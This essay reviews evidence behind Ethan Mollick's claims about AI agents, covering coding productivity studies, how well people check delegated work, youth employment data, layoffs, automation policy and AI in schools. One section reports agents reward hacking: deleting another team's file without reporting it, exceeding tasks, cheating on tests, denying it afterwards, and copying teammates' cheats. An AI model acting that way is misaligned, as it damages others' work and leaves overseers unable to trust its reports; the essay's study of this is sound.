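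This result fits poorly with Mollick's account of the conjurer, because he counts deep knowledge among the advantages that people bring to AI, and the people in this experiment who delegated most learned the least. However, the assistant was a chatbot, and the exercises took under an hour. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to delegate to the agents of late 2026 or collaborate with them and then measured quality, errors and learning together, so the evidence for or against conjuring comes from weaker comparisons.

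### Seventeen times more code

When Mollick announced the book in June, he mentioned a study suggesting that coding agents had led to "seventeen times more code being written". The figure matches one in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), who followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their projects. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Some tools complete code as a person types, some agents work while the developer watches, and other agents work alone and come back with a finished proposal. These are the average effects of adopting all three:

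| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Mollick chose the most impressive row, the 17-fold increase. A company that sells software cares more about the last row, which shows a 30% increase in releases. That is large by the standards of most new technology, but far less than 17-fold.

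Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort, such as reviewing the code. If the earlier output grows by a factor A while the effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor G:

G = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. If σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for a lack of review. If it is below 1, extra code helps little without more review. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

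If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the output of the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by 26%. After the first doubling, extra code adds almost nothing to output unless somebody has more time to review it. This is good evidence for Mollick's view that small gaps in AI's abilities create large needs for humans. The 17-fold figure is weaker evidence, whatever claim it is used to support. The limit disappears if AI can review the code without human help, which is why his "at least for now" matters here too.

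In four large app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, and it isn't clear from the data which explanation is right. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, where an agent might be useful even if nothing is released.

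Daniotti (2025) studied programmers in general, using more than 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The 3.6% figure is an average that includes programmers who hardly used AI, and most of the data predate the better agents. Even so, AI can write a large share of code while raising output only slightly, because much of that code replaces what people would have typed anyway.

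The two studies differ on who benefits. Daniotti found that experienced programmers got nearly all of the gains, whereas Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers. Weaker consultants and less experienced programmers also gained most in the early experiments. The studies may disagree partly because they compare different things. An expert can get better work out of an AI than a beginner and still gain less from it, because the expert would have done well without it. The slowdown in METR's first trial fits this, since those developers knew their projects extremely well. Mollick's claim that experts do best with AI is about the quality of the result, so evidence for it doesn't necessarily show that experts gain the most.

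### Anthropic's own figures

In the same announcement, Mollick cited figures from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and so benefits from looking productive. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Another Anthropic page, *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, reports a much smaller rise of 67% in pull requests merged per engineer, though probably for an earlier period.

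The 80% figure is even less informative than the eightfold increase. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speed-up for the engineers. The share also depends on whether one counts, for example, scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

In July Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold increase might mean. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard formula in economics:

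U = M^β

M is the increase in code, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in their total output. If they spent half their time coding, U is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work and that a line of code is worth as much as before.

Kwa doubts the second assumption. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate of this inflation is 1.83, and correcting for it reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If the model also assumes that AI helps less with important code, U falls to about 2. People also use AI to build things they would not have bothered to write without it, such as a web page his colleagues at METR made for viewing the connections between a project's tasks. He settles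 on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

A commenter on Mollick's announcement made a similar objection. The commenter's former employer had multiplied line counts by a coefficient that reflected how much work the code was doing, and used the result to estimate costs for customers.

Kwa also makes a quite different assumption from Demirer and colleagues about σ, which measures how easily code can stand in for other work. If σ were as low as 0.3 at Anthropic, Kwa calculates, AI would have to make coding 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. He finds that implausible and puts σ at 0.5 or more. The two values describe different things, since Kwa's is for the split between coding and the rest of a researcher's job, and Demirer and colleagues' is for each step from a line of code to a release. But whether more code mostly helps or mostly piles up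 depends on σ, and Anthropic could help to settle its value by publishing how its staff now divide their time.

Counts of output also leave out the hours worked and the repairs needed afterward. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports research in which developers with AI released more software but worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release. A better measure would be what the code achieved. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer guessed that a person would have needed four years to do this. That guess may be far off, but users get fewer errors either way.

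### Mollick's own demonstrations

Mollick offers a different kind of evidence when he gives an AI an ambitious project and shows readers the result. These demonstrations are like medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient. A case report can prove that something is possible or draw attention to something nobody had thought to test, but it can't show how often the thing happens.

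Mollick asked GPT-6 Astra to turn Zork, the 1977 text adventure, into a 3D action game. Zork has no pictures and describes each location in a paragraph of prose, so the model had to design how everything looked, including the grue, a monster described in the original only as likely to eat players in the dark. The model also had to turn the typed command to fight a troll into an action sequence. Readers can play the resulting game in a browser, which makes this the easiest of his September projects for an outsider to judge.

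Mollick writes that he knew enough about the subjects of the game, his reconstruction of Umberto Eco's library, and the trailers for his book to see where the AI had gone wrong and ask for another version. He names a few corrections to the trailers, such as a rejected joke, but doesn't list those for the game or the library. He gave minor creative feedback on the trailers and "never touched any production decision". He estimates that work like the game and the library would have taken people weeks, but nobody did it by hand for comparison.

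Readers also don't know how many projects Mollick tried. If an AI succeeds at one ambitious project in five, someone who tries ten has an 89% chance of at least one success to write about. Mollick's success rate may have been much higher, but the published examples would look the same. They are strong evidence that AI can make a playable game from a text adventure, but weak evidence for his broader statement that these models can "reliably do weeks worth of human work", which depends on how often they succeed.

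The release-day charts are a more demanding test, because they contain facts that other people can check. The counts of leading models and of models better than GPT-4 roughly match Epoch AI's data, but the figure of 17 weeks of work doesn't fit METR's measurements. Mollick doesn't say whether that figure came from him or from an agent. The only factual correction he mentions is the one the AI made to his arithmetic. He checked the papers cited in the book, but he doesn't say that he did the same for the charts.

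Mollick also cites Anthropic research that, in his summary, shows experts get more and better work out of AI. This fits his experience with the trailers. The research doesn't prove that expertise is the cause, since experts may also choose more suitable tasks or work in companies with better tools.

### Checking work that someone else did

A conjurer has to judge work without having seen it take shape, and experiments give reason to doubt that people check such work well. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from an AI. Recruiters who got the better AI had good reason to trust it, so they stopped looking for its mistakes. They put in less effort and made less accurate judgements than those who got a weaker one.

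Looking for mistakes isn't always enough either, because a person who checks an answer by questioning the AI that gave it may become more confident in a wrong answer. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and other members of the BCG team (2025) examined what happened when consultants challenged GPT-4's answers. It often argued harder for its original recommendation, with more data and more reassurance. Newer models may behave differently, but checking against an outside source avoids the problem with any model.

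*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 earlier experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in making decisions, and the results were better for creating content. Most of the AI systems were much simpler than today's, but the pattern is still a problem for conjurers, because a person who is worse at a task than the AI will often overrule it when it is right and accept its answer when it is wrong.

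Besides making honest mistakes, agents sometimes cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent might satisfy an automatic check without doing the job, or do the job by breaking a rule. In December the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it, so whoever assigned the job would have seen free space and no sign of a problem.

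| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between companies and between generations of models are much larger than the likely error, but small gaps near the top mean little. For Opus 5.5, the model Mollick used for his charts, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. It wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents would cheat, so everyday jobs may offer fewer chances to do so.

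The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside a task's scope or does something the rules forbid. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's results for cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When testers asked afterwards, most models would not admit to cheating. AISI used an AI monitor to review the runs and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. These models are older than those at the top of Gray Swan's table and the tasks were different, so the lower rates in that table don't establish how much agents have improved.

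The problems that users report are more ordinary. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website that gathers public complaints about AI agents, lists 3,607 incidents. In the most common type, which makes up 43% of the total, an agent did more than its user asked. Reward hacking makes up 6%. The site's compilers rate about 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many millions of jobs agents completed without incident, so the reports show what can go wrong but not how often.

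As cheating becomes rarer, it becomes harder to catch. Suppose Gray Swan's rates applied to everyday work and a manager could spot every case in the jobs she checked. She would have to check 72 finished jobs from Opus 5.5, or 373 from GPT-6.2 Astra, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of cheating. Few managers would keep checking that long, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment became less careful long before that.

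Having another AI do the checking helps somewhat. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past human engineers and caused failures of its website. The company also uses Claude to judge whether its agents' sessions succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. But a session counts as a success if the agent clearly did the job and the user didn't have to correct it, so a session with errors the user didn't notice could still count.

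When AI agents work in groups, cheating can spread from one to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The agents' instructions made passing the visible tests sufficient, which invites cheating. Even so, a conjurer whose agents share their work should probably remove a bad solution from the shared record as well as reject it.

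When an agent overlooks a case, it produces nothing for the user to check. Arnold, the educator who sorted her habits by Mollick's three categories, has an agent that follows students through the admissions process, works out who needs a letter and flags missing information. She acts on the cases it brings up, and she can easily confirm that a student on the list needs a letter. To find a student the agent has overlooked, she would have to go through all the others herself, which is the work she delegated to it.

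## What labour data and company surveys show about jobs

In his Axios interview with Mills, Mollick said that AI will affect employment, so governments should encourage companies to use it for augmentation (helping a worker do more) and not for automation (doing the work instead). He said most of the chief executives he talks to know that "pure automation is not what they want either". He also said that jobs "tend to evolve", which can feel catastrophic or exciting but doesn't happen all at once. Mills objected that the people adopting AI are chief executives under pressure to deliver profits. If she is right, Mollick's claim about what chief executives want is weaker, and it is more urgent for governments to encourage augmentation.

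The claim about gradual change is the easiest to check, because a sudden loss of jobs would show up in payroll records.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They used part of the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. A task counts fully if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half if the model would need extra software to do so.

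Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%, so there is no sign of a general loss of jobs.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore employed about 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the rest. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

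Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much in jobs highly exposed to AI as in others. "Evolve" fairly describes what happened to people who already had these jobs, but it leaves out the applicants. Layoff counts don't include a graduate who would have become a junior programmer in 2021 but finds no opening in 2026.

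The gap is growing, though more slowly than the headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% decline in the November 2025 version of the study and 13% in an earlier version. Both figures came from a regression that controlled for events at individual firms, so they aren't comparable with the new figure. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

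The researchers also used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, which distinguishes handing over a task from using Claude to help with one's own work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing over tasks. This difference shrank steadily with age. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher in occupations where people made more use of Claude as a helper.

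This supports Mollick's view that it matters how companies use AI. It is weaker support for a policy of persuading companies to use AI differently. People may hand customer-service questions to AI but not nursing decisions, for example, because the tasks themselves differ, and persuasion would not change that.

### Why the findings differ

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The best-known rival explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Iscenko and Millet (2026), in *The Trouble with Timing*, point out that almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. That is very little time for companies to rethink whom they hire. Iscenko and Millet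 work for Google, which sells AI, but their objection about timing is a good one.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths has also kept widening long after rates peaked, so rates look like a good explanation for early 2023 but a poor one for 2026. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes the gap, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make or build things, so it may miss what higher rates did to office jobs.

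Part of the fall also reversed a pandemic boom. Between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

Education makes the biggest difference to the estimate. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap to about nine points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to eight, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The payroll data can't show whether adjusting for education brings the estimate closer to AI's effect. It does if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling. But if AI does best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

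Remote work is another possible explanation, since companies may not want to train beginners they rarely see. The recruitment firm 4 Corner Resources summarises a study in which remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. But remote work can't fully explain the gap in the ADP data, because the gap also appears among bank tellers, receptionists and others who have to be on site. Over-hiring by technology companies can't fully explain it either, since leaving those companies out changes little. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that whatever is behind the gap is not going away.

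A more serious weakness is that ADP's customers may not be typical. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true gap could be zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration.

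Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same gap in two other public sources. One consists of government records of employment by industry, and the other is the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. They compared young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. This removes anything that affected exposed jobs at every age. Here are their results, converted to percentages, beside the Stanford figure:

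| Data and comparison | Young workers' shortfall in exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, against other young workers | 19% |
| Government records, against other young workers | 20% |
| Government records, also allowing for older workers | 16% |
| CPS, also allowing for older workers | 12% |
| CPS, with every occupation in every state weighted equally | 2% |

The government records agree well with ADP's, even though the government sorts people by industry instead of occupation. The household survey agrees less well, and its results depend on the method. The 2% in the last row gives a rare occupation in Wyoming as much weight as all the software developers in California, so the 12% is more relevant to the number of people affected. But the 2% means the national figure may depend on a few large occupations.

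Meng and Chen also used the government records to make the same calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. They found shortfalls of 15% and 18%, so young people in these kinds of jobs do badly in a slump even without AI. But older workers in exposed jobs also lost ground in those slumps, whereas this time they held steady and there was no recession.

A business-cycle explanation does not require a recession, though. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which companies keep their staff and open few new positions. Beginners suffer most because they depend on new openings. Young adults at every level of education have fallen behind older workers, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, and many of those without degrees do work that language models barely affect. However,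 another St. Louis Fed article, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, links 45% of the fall in young workers' employment rate to what it calls "AI job demand".

Some studies find no effect because they measure a different outcome. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey to track unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25. They focused on June to August, when new graduates look for work and the unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate in summer 2026 was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two points to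 the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

This is compatible with the Stanford result. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is employed, so she lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. She may still earn and learn less than she would have as a programmer. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a jobs crisis for graduates, but it can't show whether they got the jobs they trained for.

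Most of these studies compare occupations that AI could affect, without tracking which companies use it. Studies that do track adoption also disagree, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). In one, junior employment fell relative to senior employment at American firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that adoption was not the main cause of the decline in early-career employment. Meng and Chen mention another study, in which firms that adopted GitHub Copilot hired more junior software engineers.

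It has probably become harder for young people to get jobs exposed to AI, since payroll data and government records agree. The decline could be anywhere from a few percent to a fifth, and it is unknown how much of it AI caused.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which cites the firm's data. Cuts attributed to AI had risen by 160%, even though total cuts fell.

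The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, for all reasons, and Ohio had more than any other state. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, had just said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That one plan may account for much of the jump.

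An employer's stated reason is also hard to trust. A company that is losing customers would rather tell investors about AI than about its falling sales, and one that fears bad publicity may not mention AI. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast say a plan must name the work AI changes. It is sensible for readers to check whether job-cut announcements do this too.

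Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers do. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% had got a promotion they connected with it. In a workforce of more than 160 million, 3% would be nearly five million people. Employers have attributed only 214,218 cuts to AI since Challenger's firm began counting them in 2023. Workers may be guessing at the cause, and employers can cut staff without announcing it, so the true number could be almost anywhere between the two.

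### Productivity and labour's share of income

National statistics can't settle the matter. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. In the same quarter, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share was below half.

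Output per hour can rise because companies buy better machines of any kind, because industries with low productivity shrink, or because customers buy more from staff who had time to spare. So the 2.1% rise would be hard to attribute to AI even if it were unusually large.

Labour's share of income falls whenever pay per hour grows more slowly than the value of output per hour. If the share is 50% and output per hour grows by 2.1% in a year while pay per hour grows by 1.1%, the share falls to 49.5%. Many things could cause a one-point gap in growth, including weak bargaining power and faster depreciation of equipment, which counts as part of gross income. AI could also lower the share without replacing any workers, because chipmakers and other companies that profit from the AI boom earn a great deal with relatively few employees. The share had already been falling gradually for decades before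 ChatGPT.

The jobs total is also inconclusive. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

### What executives say and what their firms do

Mollick's evidence about chief executives comes from his conversations with them. Executives who seek out a professor known for recommending augmentation may not be typical, but larger surveys have had roughly similar results.

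*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The paper also found that employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

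The executives' forecasts give a rough split between augmentation and automation. Productivity here is output divided by the workforce, so the gain is roughly the rise in output plus the fall in employment. A little over half of the expected gain comes from producing more, and the rest from employing fewer people. Mollick is right that the expected gain isn't all automation, but a good deal of it is.

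For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found little sign that overall employment would fall soon. Large companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest increases. Baslandze and colleagues also found that routine clerical jobs were declining and demand for skilled technical staff was growing.

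According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, these executives credited AI with raising productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and expected a 3.0% gain in 2026. These figures are far more optimistic than the four-country survey's. They are also the executives' own estimates, and experiments on programmers have shown that such estimates are unreliable. The median firm in the American survey had 118 employees, and median planned spending on AI in 2026 was $35,000, or about $300 per employee for a firm of that size. A company that spends so little isn't about to replace its staff or redesign their jobs.

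Mollick told Mills that chief executives "don't know what to do with this technology", and the surveys partly support this. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey use AI regularly, but their use averages only an hour and a half a week. In an earlier interview, Prof G Media's *Why CEOs Are Getting AI Wrong*, Mollick discussed how few organisations have the imagination to redesign themselves around AI.

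Yet a chief executive can sincerely reject the idea of replacing everyone and still employ fewer people. If 10% of a company's staff leave each year and it fills only half of the vacancies, it will be 14% smaller after three years without any layoffs. Procter & Gamble could make its planned reduction by 2030 if roughly 5% to 9% of its workforce left each year and it replaced none of them. Mollick and his colleagues found at the same company that one person with AI could match a pair without it. The company may well be augmenting its product developers while automating its supply chain.

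The hiring data suggest that many firms behave like this, opening fewer jobs to beginners but dismissing few extra workers. But the employers that Challenger's firm tracks have announced 36% more planned hiring in 2026 than the year before.

### Whether profit pressure leads to automation

Mollick answered Mills's objection by saying that firing everyone and using AI instead is "not how you build competitive advantage". The economic argument for this is sound but limited. Competitors can buy the same agents at the same price, so the savings won't give a company an advantage for long, whereas experienced staff who know how to use AI are harder to copy.

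But a company may have to automate even if competition removes any lasting advantage from doing so. If a rival cuts its costs by a tenth by automating and lowers its prices, a company that keeps all its staff may lose its customers.

What happens to employment then depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a service, and competition halves the price too. Employment changes by a factor of

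2^(ε − 1)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If ε is 0.5, sales grow by 41% and employment falls by 29%. If ε is 1, sales double and employment stays the same. If ε is 1.5, sales nearly triple and employment grows by 41%. Cheaper software might well find many new buyers, but few people will want twice as many tax returns.

If the company faces no serious competition, it can keep the old price and take the saving as profit. Then sales don't grow and employment falls by half. So pressure to raise profits threatens jobs most where customers have little use for more of the product or have no other good supplier.

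Two other arguments favour Mills. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, economists who study automation, use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. Companies will still buy these machines, but they raise productivity too little to create much new demand for labour elsewhere. Training is also expensive, and a trained worker can leave, so each company would prefer to let others train beginners and hire them later. If AI can do a beginner's tasks, a company loses little at first by leaving the training to others. Every chief executive Mollick talks to might want experienced staff in ten years' time and still not want to pay to train beginners now.

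### What a policy for augmentation might involve

Mollick did not tell Mills which policies he had in mind, but economists have proposed several. The most researched concerns tax. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the effective American tax rate on labour was at least 25%, while the rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. A company can therefore save money by replacing a worker with software, even when the software would cost more than the worker if both were taxed equally.

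In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing labour and software more equally. A government could do this by cutting payroll taxes, taxing software more heavily, or both. But a tax on software also falls on tools that help workers, and may slow investment that would have raised their pay.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also want governments to develop their own expertise in AI, partly to judge which tools are good enough for publicly funded schools and health care. Public buyers could go further and require tools to augment workers. A hospital authority, for example, could ask bidders to show that nurses who use a tool make fewer mistakes, instead of asking how many posts it would save. This would cost taxpayers more in the short run if the tools that saved posts were cheaper.

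Training subsidies address the problem that trained workers can leave. In 2017 Britain introduced a levy of 0.5% on large employers' pay bills, which they could get back by spending it on apprenticeships. Such a scheme at least helps the age group that seems to be losing out. But a levy on pay also makes people more expensive to employ, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. A government that wanted to subsidise training and make people cheaper to employ would do better to fund the training from another tax.

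Consultation leaves decisions about AI to the people who know the work. German employers that plan to use AI in working procedures must inform and consult the works council, which staff elect, and since 2021 it has been easier for the council to call in an expert. In the United States, the Writers Guild won a contract in 2023 that stops film studios from requiring writers to use AI. Both arrangements protect people who already have jobs. The ADP data suggest that the losses fall on people whom companies never hired, who have no seat on a works council. Existing staff might accept a freeze on junior hiring to protect their own jobs.

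Any policy that rewards augmentation directly has to define it. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, a monthly record for the industry. Suppose an insurance office has 25 adjusters who each work 40 hours a week, and together they settle 1,000 claims a week at an hour each. The company then buys a tool that reads each claim and drafts a decision and a letter. Checking the draft takes 15 minutes for each of the 800 routine claims, while the 200 difficult ones still take an hour each. The same weekly work now takes 400 hours, which is enough for ten adjusters.

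If the insurer keeps ten adjusters and lets the others go, the tool has automated 15 jobs. If it keeps all 25, the tool has augmented them, because they can settle 2,500 claims a week or use the spare 600 hours to visit damaged homes and talk to customers. The software is the same in both cases. It can also have both effects in one office without any change in staff numbers, when senior adjusters spend more of the day on difficult claims that need their experience and trainees lose the routine ones they used to learn from.

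A tax credit for buying augmenting software would reach the insurer before it had decided whether to use the software to help staff or replace them, and every vendor would call its product an assistant. Tying the credit to staff numbers would reward insurers that were growing anyway and penalise those that were losing customers. Looking at how people use the tool is no better, because an adjuster who rewrites its draft and one who accepts it may be equally likely to keep their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a related difficulty with Anthropic's data. In conversations from early 2025, the occupations that used Claude most as a helper had some of the fastest growth in young people's employment. When the researchers used later conversations, that pattern became mixed, while the pattern for automation remained.

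Equal taxes on labour and software avoid the problem because nobody has to classify the tool. They would make keeping all 25 adjusters cheaper for the insurer, though it could still decide it needs only ten.

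## Trials of AI in schools and medicine

Mollick told Mills that AI is "damaging schools" but could also be a "universal tutor". He added that it might improve health care, and not only by curing cancer. Experiments support both of his claims about schools. AI can leave students knowing less when it does their work for them, but it has raised test scores when teachers built lessons around it. The medical trials are also encouraging, though they have mostly measured things other than patients' health.

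### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a Turkish experiment reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani, who also teaches at Wharton, and colleagues. Nearly a thousand high school students practised maths with their usual books and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answers. They then took an exam without help. Compared with students who had only books and notes, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam, so it avoided the harm but produced no measurable extra learning.

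Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review that Walker, Fesler and colleagues published in November, includes several newer studies. In Brazil, undergraduates with AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In Canada, beginners who had AI write whole programs did well on the coding task but understood little of the code. American college students who mostly used AI to draft essays wrote better essays with it but lost the advantage on a later essay without it. This last comparison is weaker evidence because the students chose how to use the AI.

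These experiments show what AI can do to learning, but not whether it is doing so in ordinary schools. The best clue in the review comes from an American maths platform that sets both written problems and problems based on graphs. Students can paste a written problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem takes more effort to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students began to spend less time on the written problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on written problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests, where AI was harder to use. If they had only become more efficient, their supervised results should not have suffered.

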